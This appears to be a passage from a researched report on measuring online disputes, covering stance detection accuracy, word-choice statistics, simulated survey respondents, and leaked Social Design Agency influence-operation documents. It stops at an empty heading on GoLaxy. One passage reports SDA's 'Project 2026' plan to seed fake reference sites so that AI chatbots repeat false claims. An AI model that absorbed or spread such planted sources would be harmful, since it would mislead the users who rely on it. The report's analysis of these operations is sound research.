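Koyama and colleagues grouped DeepSeek's explanations of people's reasons rather than the posts themselves, because the posts were full of links and code fragments. The topics therefore depend partly on how DeepSeek worded the explanations. If it tends to explain every complaint about a secretive council in the same few words, those complaints will look more alike than they were. Repeating the grouping would not reveal the problem, since each run would start from the same explanations.

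Topic models identify what people discuss, not whether they disagree about it. A forum may discuss a subject constantly because everyone agrees about it. If half the threads about the library are about its cost, residents may be fighting over the budget, or they may all want to see the budget.

### Which side a post is on

A resident might write that closing the old branch would be "harsh but necessary". The word "harsh" makes the tone negative, but the resident supports the closure. Software that inferred stance from sentiment would count this resident as an opponent, and would count the writer of the cheerful post against the cycle lane as a supporter.

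*Stance Detection* suggests asking whether the writer agrees with a proposition, since people can take a position without expressing any feeling. For example, a resident can agree that the council should close the old branch and still call the consequences "harsh".

Better sentiment analysis would not solve this problem. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label more than 4,000 tweets for both tone and stance on five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. They then tested how well a program could identify stance if it knew every tweet's tone. For each target, the program could use whichever of two rules worked better: treating positive tweets as support and negative ones as opposition, or the reverse.

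Even with these advantages, the program scored only 57.2 out of 100, while always guessing the most common stance on each target would have scored 65.2. A simple classifier trained on the words and letter sequences in labelled tweets scored 69.0. If all five targets count equally, the program beats guessing by 53.1 to 40.1, but the classifier still scores higher, at 58.0. Tone therefore carries some information about stance, but much less than one might expect, and it should carry the least in a bitter dispute, where both sides are angry.

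The same study shows why a stance classifier needs two inputs, a text and a target. One tweet called Jeb Bush the only sane candidate among the Republicans, which is in favour of Bush but against Donald Trump. The wording of the target matters too, since a tweet in favour of legal abortion is against the target if that target is the pro-life movement. About two thirds of the tweets on abortion mentioned neither abortion nor the names of the two movements, so a search for those terms would have missed them.

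In 2016, researchers trained a separate classifier for each target on hundreds of labelled tweets. They now usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of general text. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Arabic tweets in which teams gave language models written instructions, trained them further on labelled examples, or combined several methods. The competition tested them on targets missing from the training data, such as electric cars and a switch to three school terms a year. An analyst studying the library dispute faces the same situation, because nobody has labelled a thousand posts about that branch.

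Koyama and colleagues gave DeepSeek written instructions with six steps of reasoning for each post and three rules, which two engineers had agreed on after reading a sample. One rule was to label a post as against data centres if it expressed concern about water, electricity, costs or health. Another was to label it as in favour if it mentioned a benefit. DeepSeek's labels matched the engineers' fairly well, though less closely than the engineers' labels matched each other.

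The rule that counts anyone who raises a concern as an opponent is questionable. Someone who worries about a data centre's water use may still want the jobs, just as a resident may think the new library too expensive and still want it. Counting them as opponents is close to the mistake of confusing tone with stance. The rule may do little harm in a debate where most people who raise concerns are opposed, but an analyst who applied it to the library would overstate the opposition. Giving a language model background information about the target is not an easy fix. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, found that it usually made the models' labels worse, because the labels tended to follow the slant of the text the models were given.

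On data centres, 31% of posts were against, 12% were in favour and 57% were neither. Posts against data centres attracted 43,946 comments, compared with 5,154 for posts in favour. The comment counts measure attention rather than commenters' opinions, because each comment was grouped under the stance of the post above it. A comment defending data centres under a post against them would have counted towards the 43,946.

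All of this assumes that the analyst knows which targets to ask about. Several recent systems find them automatically:

- *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), a study of reporting on the war in Ukraine, had a language model first list the people, things and events that a sentence might take a position on, and then classify the attitude to each one.
- *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026) extracted targets from social media posts, translated them into English and merged those that meant nearly the same thing. In the library forum, this would combine "closing the branch" with "shutting the old library".
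- *Directed Social Regard* (2026) marked each target within a message and gave it several scores on continuous scales, so that mild criticism of the council and outright condemnation of it would no longer receive the same label.

### Which words each group prefers

Two groups can discuss the same subject in different words, and the differences are often a clue to how each group sees it. The standard way to find them comes from Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*. The input is two collections of text, such as all the posts by group A and all the posts by group B. For each word, the calculation compares its odds in the two collections:

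odds = number of times a group uses the word ÷ number of other words the group writes

log-odds ratio = natural logarithm of (odds in group A ÷ odds in group B)

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical around zero. A word whose odds are three times as high in group A as in group B gets about +1.1, and a word with the reverse ratio gets about −1.1.

Suppose each group in the library forum has written 10,000 words. Group A uses "heritage" 10 times and group B uses it 30 times, so the log ratio is about −1.1. Group A uses "gargoyle" once and group B uses it three times, which gives the same log ratio. But "gargoyle" is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups, because one resident interested in stonework could account for all three of group B's uses. The method therefore divides each log ratio by its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance. In a simple version,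 the standard error is the square root of 1/10 + 1/30 for "heritage" and of 1/1 + 1/3 for "gargoyle". The resulting z-scores are about −3.0 and −0.95.

*Distinguishing words*, a guide to a current software package that includes the method, treats z-scores above 1.96 or below -1.96 as statistically significant. "Heritage" meets this threshold, but "gargoyle" does not. The full method also adds a small amount to every count before comparing them, which further limits the scores of rare words. The output is a list of words ranked by z-score, with the words group A favours at one end and those group B favours at the other.

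An analyst can compare periods in a similar way. Koyama and colleagues used BERTopic's formula for distinctive words and found that phrases specifically about water use first became prominent in the data centre discussions in 2025. Earlier discussions of the environment had featured phrases such as "climate change" and "solar panels".

Comparing word use fails when both sides use the same words. The groups of arguments against data centres shared much of their vocabulary, and "electricity" was among the top words in three of the four. But some posts presented electricity as a scarce resource, and others as something officials had secretly promised to a company. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* found something similar in 87,617 messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine channels. Both sides wrote about death and victims in the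 same terms, but pro-Israel channels mostly used the neutral style of a news report, while pro-Palestine channels were markedly more negative. The researchers saw this difference only when they looked at sentiment, stance and framing together. Sentiment is therefore a poor measure of which side someone is on, but it can show how the sides differ once the analyst knows which is which.

In the library forum, both groups might write "children" equally often, with one group thinking of a larger reading room and the other of a branch that children can walk to. Counting words can't reveal this difference, so analysts now tend to have a language model read the posts and label their framing, as Khare and colleagues did with the Reddit comments on India and Pakistan. Word counting still has the advantage that anyone can check the arithmetic.

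### One table for the library

Suppose the residents' votes on each other's posts divide the library forum into groups A and B. A stance classifier then scores every post on three proposals: +1 if it is in favour, −1 if it is against and 0 if it is neither. The first two columns of figures below show each group's average scores.

| Proposal | Mean stance, group A | Mean stance, group B | Gap between the groups | Lower of the two means |
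|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the costs | +0.7 | +0.6 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Close the old branch | +0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Add parking | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The gap is the difference between the two means. It can range from 0 to 2 and is largest for closing the old branch (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1), the proposal the groups disagree about most. The lower mean measures support for a proposal in the group that likes it less, so it can be high only if both groups are in favour. It is highest for publishing the costs (+0.6), the proposal with the most common ground.

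A small gap alone does not show common ground. The gap on parking is only 0.2, but neither group wants more parking very much, so a mediator who proposed it as a compromise would please almost nobody. Using the lower of the two groups' means avoids this mistake but misses shared opposition. If both groups strongly opposed selling the library's rare books, with means of −0.7 and −0.6, the lower mean of −0.7 would hide their agreement. The analyst can fix this by rewording the proposal as keeping the books.

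Averages also hide disagreement inside a group. Group A's +0.1 on parking could mean that 10% of its posts are in favour and the rest take no position, or that 55% are in favour and 45% against. In the second case, parking divides group A quite sharply, but a table that compares only the averages of A and B won't show it. It would help to report the share of posts for, against and neither alongside each mean.

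The zeros can also mislead, because "neither" describes a post and not its author. If many residents with strong views on the branch mostly post about opening hours, their zeros will pull the mean towards the middle and make the dispute look milder than it is. Averaging over posts also gives a resident who writes fifty posts fifty times the weight of a resident who writes one. To estimate what residents think, rather than what the forum looks like, an analyst should first average each resident's posts and then average the residents. Even then, small differences, such as the 0.1 gap on publishing the costs, may be no larger than the classifier's errors.

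The table also doesn't show how angry anyone is. To measure that, the analyst would have to use the votes to calculate antagonism for the threads about the branch. Nor can the table predict how residents would react to a particular message about the branch, because its figures describe only what they have already written.

A mediator could begin with the last column and ask the council to publish the costs, which both groups want, before anyone tries to settle the future of the branch. Some ranking systems similarly reward posts that people on different sides approve of. A manipulator who wanted the town to keep fighting would look at the second-to-last column and pick the branch. Both would need the same posts, classifier and groups, and their analyses would differ only in which column they sorted by.

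## How accurate these measurements are

The library table is only as accurate as the labels it is built from. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a program's labels with the labels people gave the same texts. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for four general-purpose language models and for Jev, a cheaper model built to pick one option from a fixed list. The models labelled 3,006 English texts and the last message in each of 2,584 Chinese conversations as for, against or neutral towards a target.

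| Model | Accuracy, single texts | Accuracy, conversations | Conversations where the model confused for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | 10.6% |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% | 17.9% |

The models look almost equally good on single texts, but they differ a lot on conversations, which are closer to what an analyst finds on a forum. GPT-5.6 mislabelled about a quarter of the conversations, but 95% of its errors involved the neutral label. Qwen3.8-Flash confused the two sides 13 times as often as GPT-5.6 did. The conversations were in Chinese, so the test doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the language and how much from following a discussion. Newer models might do better, and so might the same models with step-by-step reasoning,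 which the researchers had switched off.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Labelling all the English texts cost $3.90 with GPT-5.6 and seven cents with Jev.

### What makes a stance hard to read

In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) scored texts on seven sources of difficulty, such as sarcasm, an unnamed target or a missing earlier message. Among texts that took a side, accuracy was 75.5% for the easiest, 60.5% for the middle group and 32.3% for the hardest, which is about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are probably out of date. The drop in accuracy on harder texts may last longer, since GPT-4o did better overall than the smaller GPT-4o mini but still struggled with the same kinds of text.

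The type of error also depended on how difficult the text was. The models labelled too many of the easier texts "against". On the hardest ones they overused "none", giving that label to 68 of the 87 difficult tweets that opposed their target. A classifier like this would overstate opposition among residents who write plainly and miss it among those who only hint at it.

Much of the inaccuracy comes from posts that don't name their target. In the tweets, accuracy fell from 90.9% when the text named its target to 60.7% when the target was least visible. A resident who writes "my gran can't get to the new site" probably opposes closing the old branch, but the post doesn't mention the closure.

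Sarcasm is difficult for a different reason. Its literal meaning differs from the intended one. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on political stance but still had difficulty with sarcasm. "Yeah, right" can express agreement or dismissal, and a reader often needs the previous message to tell which.

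Community slang can hide what a post is about from outsiders. If residents call the new library "the fish tank", a model may misclassify a post about it as being about fish. Looking up the slang may not help, because general reference works rarely cover a forum's private terms. When Niu and Zhang gave a model Wikipedia articles to help with the hardest tweets, its accuracy went from 58.3% to 57.8%. Having several copies of the model debate the answer lowered it to 47.1%.

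Background information can introduce a large bias. In Nguyen and Kim's tests on tweets about Covid-19, Wikipedia excerpts reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 64.1% to about 55%. When they rewrote the excerpts to be hostile to the target, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on tweets about American politicians fell from 83.6% to 65.6%. Accuracy still usually fell when they told models to use the information without adopting its stance. These models are also older, but an analyst who pastes a campaign leaflet into the instructions as "background" is taking a similar risk.

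The wording of the question may matter as well. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked models for their own views on political issues and swapped loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. The study didn't test labelling other people's posts, but it would be prudent to word the question in each side's vocabulary and see whether the labels change.

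### A real case: data centres on Reddit

In the data centre study by Koyama and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek v3.1 labelled 246 of 798 posts as against data centres, 96 as in favour and 456 as taking no stance. (The paper's tables count three fewer posts against.) To check the labels, two engineers each labelled 300 of the posts by hand. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two engineers and averaged 0.656 between DeepSeek and each engineer.

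The researchers describe this as 83% of the human ceiling, since 0.656 ÷ 0.786 is about 0.83. That doesn't mean 83% of the labels were right. The engineers who labelled the posts also wrote the labelling rules, so their agreement with DeepSeek mostly shows that it can apply those rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules capture what people meant, and the rule that counts a worried post as opposed is doubtful.

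The labels were least precise for posts in favour. When the researchers read those 96 posts to find common themes, they kept only 12 and set aside the rest because they fitted no theme or seemed not to be in favour. Three of the 12 were stock-market commentary, whose writers may have had no view on having a data centre nearby. The count of 96 may therefore overstate local support, just as the count of 246 may overstate opposition.

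Reddit posts against data centres had much higher scores than posts in favour, but their upvote ratios did not differ significantly. A post's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and its upvote ratio is the share of its votes that are upvotes. A post with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes has the same ratio as a post with 9 and 1, but a score of 800 instead of 8.

Opposition thus attracted more attention, but readers did not downvote supporters disproportionately. An analyst who looked only at scores might have reported that the community punishes dissent. But the ratios don't prove that readers were tolerant, because people choose where to post. An investor who praises a data centre company to other investors, for example, can expect a friendly reception.

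### How errors change a gap

Suppose a classifier flips the sign of 20% of stances, reading one supporter in five as an opponent and one opponent in five as a supporter. Each flipped post removes a +1 and adds a −1, or the reverse, so each group's average shrinks by twice the share flipped:

measured mean = (1 − 2 × share flipped) × true mean

Group A's average on closing the old branch falls from +0.6 to +0.36, and group B's rises from −0.5 to −0.3. The measured gap is therefore 0.66 instead of the true 1.1, which makes the town look much less divided than it is. If the classifier labels 20% of stances "neither" instead of reversing them, the measured gap is 0.88, so missing a stance shrinks the gap half as much as reversing it.

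Putting people in the wrong group also shrinks the measured gap, because it mixes members of different groups and pulls their averages together (*Who Gets Counted?*, 2026). If groups A and B are the same size and the software assigns 20% of each to the other, the gap again falls from 1.1 to 0.66. With both kinds of error, it falls to about 0.40.

Errors of this kind hide a division but don't create a false one. Unequal errors can, which makes them worse. Suppose both groups average +0.6 on keeping the library's rare books, but the classifier flips 10% of group A's stances and 30% of group B's. Group A's measured average is then +0.48 and group B's is +0.24. This false gap of 0.24 is larger than the gap on parking (0.2).

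One group's posts can easily be harder to interpret than another's, for instance because its members are more sarcastic. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model from Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognize opposition to marijuana when the author wrote simply. The five models tested treated African American English and standard American English much alike. All five were small or old, so current models may not stereotype simple writing in the same way.

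Other tests of unequal errors have mixed results. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual human raters. On one dataset, the model's labels differed from those of Black raters 38% of the time and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time, but on two other datasets there was no significant difference. An analyst therefore has to check the error rate for each group separately.

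*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that a language model's labels can lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion even when they are accurate overall. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and settings. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that different models make different errors, so two careful analysts could reach different findings from the same posts just by choosing different models.

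If the analyst knows how often the classifier flips each group's stances, they can also reverse the formula. Dividing group B's +0.24 by 0.4 restores the true +0.6. But the analyst has to estimate the error rate from hand-labelled posts, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 100 such posts, a true rate of 30% could easily be estimated as anything from 21% to 39%. The corrected average would then lie anywhere between +0.41 and an impossible +1.09.

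### Who is missing from the data

Even if every post were labeled correctly, the labels would describe only the people who post. Suppose 1,000 residents read the library forum and 100 of them write on it. If the silent readers in each group hold the same views half as strongly, the gap of 1.1 among the writers is only about 0.6 among all 1,000. It is reasonable to guess that people with mild opinions post less, but researchers can't measure how mild the silent readers' views are by collecting more posts from the same 100 people.

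Opinion among people who don't use the platform is even harder to measure. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent the communities where companies build data centres. The two surveys they cite differ too much to provide a clear check on the Reddit results. In a Pew Research Center survey, 30% of Americans said data centres reduce the quality of life of people nearby and 6% said they improve it. In a survey by Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres, 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. Reddit's ratio of 2.6 opposing posts to every favourable one falls between the two.

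Researchers can also lose people while preparing the data. Koyama and colleagues removed posts that nobody had commented on and short posts with little engagement. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it also removes views that drew little response.

A few popular news stories can obscure even the views that remain. Complaints about water and electricity were the most common kind of post against data centres, far ahead of calls to pause construction. But the five phrases with the most engagement in those posts came from three news stories, one of them about Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a pause. Someone who read only the most popular posts would get a poor idea of what most opponents were worried about.

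A few heavy posters can also outweigh everyone else. Averaging by resident corrects for this, but not for fake accounts, since one operator with ten accounts counts as ten residents. If group B has 50 real members averaging −0.5 and an operator adds ten accounts that always oppose the closure, the group's average becomes −0.58. The fake accounts could also change which groups the software finds by voting for one another. This is a practical concern for the Reddit data because investigators have found a covert campaign about data centres.

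### From a gap to a prediction

Even if the gap on closing the branch really is 1.1, it doesn't show that more posts about the branch would push the two groups further apart, because it measures only their current positions. Both groups may have heard every argument already, in which case a hundred more posts would be unlikely to move them. The posts might also prompt someone to propose a compromise. Or the groups may have disagreed for years about something else, such as taxes, and the framing merely reveals that disagreement.

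A dispute can even become less bitter when people discuss it. In 2019, America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters to deliberate on immigration, healthcare and other contested subjects, using balanced briefing materials. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that their hostility towards the other party fell slightly afterwards, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. A provocateur would not supply balanced briefings, so the result doesn't show that divisive posts are harmless. But the subjects were among the most divisive in American politics, and spending more time on them did not by itself make people more hostile.

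To measure the effect of a framing, a researcher has to show it to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others and compare the two groups afterwards. Comparing the forum before and after a burst of posts gives only weak evidence, because whatever prompted the posts may also have changed people's minds.

### Simulated residents

Experiments take time and willing participants. A less demanding method, called silicon sampling, is to have a language model answer as if it were each resident. It can work well when the model has a lot of information about the person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes a study in which models used two-hour interviews with real people to predict their survey answers. The predictions were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers when they took the survey again later. Most silicon sampling uses much less information, such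 as a person's age, sex and party.

Simulations based on such details can correctly estimate how many people hold each view but be wrong about which views the same people hold. Suppose half a town wants to close the old branch and half wants more parking. In the real town, these might be the same half, which would create two clear factions. In a simulated town with identical totals, the two views might be unrelated, so there would be no factions.

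*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested for this problem using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. It measured how far real people were from the most similar simulated person, on a scale where 1 is as close as another sample of real people would be and higher is worse. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring connections between answers, did better, at 1.16.

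The crude program had an advantage because it used the real totals. When the researchers corrected the models' totals too, the models scored 1.13 to 1.15, only slightly better than a program with no information about how opinions go together. This matters a lot for studying factions, which exist only because people's positions on different disputes go together.

Predicting reactions is harder still. Wali and Tayyab gave simulated versions of the America in One Room participants the same kind of balanced briefing and measured the change in hostility towards the other party:

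| Respondents | Change in hostility (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Real partisans became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile, DeepSeek's barely changed, and the other models' changed five to seven times too much. The comparison is imperfect because the real participants also talked to one another. However, when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on subjects like gardening and the history of pasta, hostility fell by 0.75 among both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's simulated partisans. Few real partisans would become that much less hostile after reading such articles.

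Simulation did better in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as that of human forecasters. However, the predictions were too large, which a high correlation doesn't rule out. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is five times the true effect.

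*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that three language models misjudged the effects of messages in a climate change experiment by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for simple regressions based on participants' demographics. The regressions were fitted to other participants' answers, which the language models did not have. But the language models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting individual answers, so a simulation can look realistic and still estimate a message's effect poorly.

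For someone comparing messages, a correct ranking could be useful even if the estimated effect sizes are wrong. But a ranking that is accurate for Americans in general may not hold for one faction. *SimBench* (2025), a test of 45 models on 20 datasets, found that even the best model had limited ability to simulate people and that models did worse on specific demographic groups. A study of Singapore cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found simulations more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. A faction on one town's forum is a much narrower group than any of these, and models have probably been trained on far less text about it.

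## What leaked and seized documents show about operators' audience research

Influence operators also study factions and their disputes, but they seldom explain how. Most of what outsiders know comes from internal papers that leaked or that investigators seized. Papers from two contractors, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and GoLaxy, are especially detailed. SDA is a Moscow public relations company that works for the Russian government, and GoLaxy is a Beijing technology firm that grew out of a state research institute.

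Leaked and seized documents are good evidence of what a contractor intended and how it organized its work. They are weaker evidence of results, because contractors write many of them to win money or please a superior.

### What the Social Design Agency planned

SDA's best-known campaign is Doppelganger, which since 2022 has published pro-Russian articles on copies of real news sites, including those of *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. Much of the public evidence about its planning comes from the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which an FBI agent wrote to justify seizing 32 web domains. The affidavit attaches translations of twelve SDA documents and quotes from many others.

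Ilya Gambashidze, who leads SDA, took notes on at least 20 meetings with Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. At one of them, in July 2022, the group decided to focus on Germany because "the Germans are more dependent than the French". The quoted notes mention no survey or data behind this choice. At another meeting, in January 2023, Gambashidze was told to list ways to stir up ethnic, religious, racial and political conflicts in the target countries.

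One SDA project, called "International Conflict Incitement", aimed to "escalate internal tensions in the countries allied with the United States" and so promote Russia's interests. The proposed tools included false stories, fake videos and comments on social media. According to the affidavit, the project targeted only Germany and France, but DFRLab's *Doppelganger*, a case study by researchers who track disinformation, treats it as the rationale for the whole campaign.

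The Doppelganger project's documents state its intent very directly, but the project doesn't seem to have needed much research. emptywheel's *The Doppelganger Dossier* (2024), a blog's guide to the exhibits, picks out two proposals for causing political chaos that anyone who followed the news could have suggested: presenting Germany's far-right AfD party as martyrs and stoking anger about President Macron's raising of the French retirement age.

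Other SDA projects aimed mainly to persuade. Its proposal for Israel aimed to detach the country from the West's position on Ukraine, and its key measure of success was an increase in the number of Israelis who supported Russia. The "Good Old U.S.A. Project", which SDA began developing in the autumn of 2023, aimed to convince Americans that their government should deal with problems at home instead of spending money on Ukraine. It included separate messages for voters in six swing states. A third proposal, the "Guerrilla Media Campaign in the United States", relied more directly on division and listed eight topics for exploiting American polarization.

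The descriptions of these audiences were often crude. The guerrilla campaign proposal described one American party's supporters as globalists who wanted to pervert traditional values, and the other's as "normal people". The Israeli proposal said that left-wing protesters wanted to bring the "Maidan" to Israel, a reference to the uprising that toppled Ukraine's president in 2014. An operator who believed this would probably misjudge how half the audience would react. The proposals were written for officials who might have liked to hear such claims, so they may not reflect what the operators believed, but that would make the analysis even less useful as research.

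The campaign could also draw on people who knew the target countries. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) lists Foreign Ministry officials and graduates of MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats, among those behind the European operation. Some of them may have known more about French or German quarrels than they could have learned from software.

### How SDA monitored opinion

SDA's fullest description of audience research is a 26-page manual for a 2024 campaign in Ukraine. The manual divides the work into monitoring, analysis, writing and distribution. The campaign had four main subjects: undermining the country's leaders, discord among its elites, the army's loss of morale and "sowing discord in the population".

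A central product in the manual was a weekly dashboard called "Globe of Ukraine". It would show which stories Ukrainian government media were promoting, which drew the most discussion on social networks and how long each lasted. It would also track how far Russian, Western and SDA's own stories had spread. Other products included an analysis of trends in users' comments and a "sensitivity index" based on how people commented. Most of this resembles commercial media monitoring.

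For each item in its Facebook advertising plan, SDA would choose the group to which it could do "the greatest psychological damage", watch how people reacted and adjust later advertising according to which group had suffered most. It would also use people's comments to map the topics that provoked the strongest emotions. This is close to the argument that operators can use opinion mining to divide a community, but SDA planned to learn from reactions to its own messages as well as from existing discussions.

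However, the strongest reaction isn't necessarily the one an operator wants. The manual acknowledged that most Ukrainians on social networks rejected any pro-Russian message. If an advertisement draws a thousand furious comments, readers may be turning against one another or united in anger at whoever placed it. Software that ranked topics by emotional response would score both cases the same. SDA's staff could read the comments to find out which had happened, but they had a motive to choose the more flattering interpretation.

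SDA also kept lists of accounts to monitor. One named more than 2,800 people in 81 countries whom SDA considered influencers, including politicians, journalists and comedians. Another named over 1,900 "anti-influencers" from 52 countries, which the FBI agent took to mean people whose posts went against Russia's objectives. US-based accounts made up 21% of the first list (roughly 590 accounts) and 26% of the second (roughly 490).

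After the affidavit came out, some people claimed that Russia was paying everyone on the first list. emptywheel's *Doppelgänger Debunking* objects that the affidavit describes only monitoring and contains no claim that SDA paid them. The second list supports this objection, because SDA is very unlikely to have recruited 1,900 of its opponents. An operator can also exploit a politician's posts without the politician knowing. Accusing people for appearing on such a list would be unfair and could deepen the distrust that SDA was trying to create.

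According to the affidavit, SDA put its monitoring results into dashboards and used trends in public opinion to judge whether its campaigns were working. But German support for Ukraine could fall because of high gas prices, whether or not anyone had read SDA's articles.

### What the Russian operators carried out, and who saw it

Some of these plans became real operations. SDA had at least 27 invoices for translation work, and the file names on one from December 2023 matched headlines on the fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. Records from Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed that the campaign bought advertisements attacking American politicians. Invoices and platform records are more reliable than proposals, which are written to impress clients. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) also found that SDA used Meta's advertising system to spread propaganda in Europe and beyond.

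The Israeli plan also seems to have gone ahead in some form. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports that Kremlin-linked operatives used fake media and invented experts in Israel, and that they were still active shortly before the October 2026 election.

The campaign produced a lot of text. SDA aimed for 60,000 social media comments a month for France and Germany combined. In a four-week period around the start of 2024, experts working for the German foreign ministry found more than a million German-language tweets from over 50,000 fake accounts, according to a *Spiegel* article that SDA kept in its files.

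There is much less evidence that people read this material, and SDA's own forecasts don't show that they did. In the Ukrainian manual, SDA predicted that 50,000 comments a month in regional online groups would produce 10 million views and an engagement rate of 4%, or 200 views and eight reactions per comment. It gave no basis for expecting so many.

The manual's most striking example of success was the work of Morning Dagestan, a Telegram channel, rather than of SDA. The manual described the channel as anti-Russian, blamed it for the October 2023 riot at Makhachkala airport in southern Russia, and proposed using the same approach in Ukraine. Even if the manual was right about the riot, this would show only that an online channel can contribute to unrest under some conditions, not that SDA could do the same in Ukraine.

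More is known about the audience for some sites that the Russian campaign created for particular groups of Americans. DFRLab examined three of them:

| Site | Intended readers | Typical subjects | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyPride | LGBTQ+ Americans | Trans youth, athletes, "woke wars" | Some posts on a linked Instagram account passed 500,000 views |
| Cropmarket Chronicles | Agricultural workers in Texas | Migration, gun control, tradition | DFRLab gives no figures |
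| Holy Land Herald | Jewish Americans | Israel, antisemitism, US politics | A linked Instagram account drew far less engagement than MyPride's |

These sites are not direct evidence of SDA's research. The affidavit attributes MyPride and Holy Land Herald to ANO Dialog, a separate organization that also worked under the Presidential Administration. Cropmarket Chronicles is not among the domains in the affidavit; DFRLab attributed it to Doppelganger.

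The sites show little sign of careful audience research. Cropmarket Chronicles published mostly partisan politics and copied one article about Chinese-owned farmland from *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper. MyPride, which at first appeared to support LGBTQ+ people, ran an article about "LGBTQIA+ propaganda" in television shows. The operators may have wanted to provoke its readers, or may have reused a story written for somebody else. Choosing an audience by identity or occupation doesn't require opinion mining, and neither does CSET's "narrative wedging".

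MyPride's Instagram account attracted followers with memes, so its popularity may have had little to do with division. DFRLab suggests that the account aimed at Jewish Americans did worse because it didn't rely on memes. Half a million views is a sizable audience for a post, but the figure doesn't show how many of the viewers were LGBTQ+, visited the site or came to dislike anyone more.

In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), Pamment and Tsurtsumia of Lund University assessed SDA using more than 3,000 leaked documents. They concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that countermeasures had not worked as intended and that SDA had exploited them to strengthen its own position.

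In one of the affidavit's exhibits, SDA's staff summarized 15 publications about the campaign, by organizations such as Meta, *Le Monde* and the French government, and presented them as proof that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". The excerpts mostly describe the campaign's size, methods and aims rather than show that it worked. But an official in Moscow who read the summary might have approved more funding even if the fake articles had hardly any readers. Researchers can make a similar mistake if they cite SDA's confidence as a sign of its success, because that confidence may be based on other researchers' alarm.

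More SDA documents leaked in 2026, and some describe plans that depend less on understanding an audience. The Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reviews 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026. Under "Project 2026", SDA proposed to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, partly to influence what AI chatbots tell people. An operator who can plant false information in a chatbot's sources has less need to know which faction a user belongs to.

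The leaked messages also cover offline provocations. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, they include a report on a September 2025 operation in which people left pigs' heads marked "Macron" beside mosques and Islamic centres in Paris. Such an act could set people against each other without any analysis of what they write online. In another conversation, about vandalism in Germany staged to look like the work of Green party supporters, one participant shared a news report and commented that "they're writing about us". The operators apparently treated press coverage as a measure of success here too.

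One message in the newer leak contains questions for Gambashidze from an official in the Presidential Administration, including why he had taken notes on closed meetings and whether he had planned to share them. If the message is genuine, it is good evidence that the older notes are too. But the notes being genuine would not make SDA's plans more likely to have worked. The same newsletter reports that SDA's plan to keep Viktor Orbán in power in Hungary failed.

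### GoLaxy's claims about its own system

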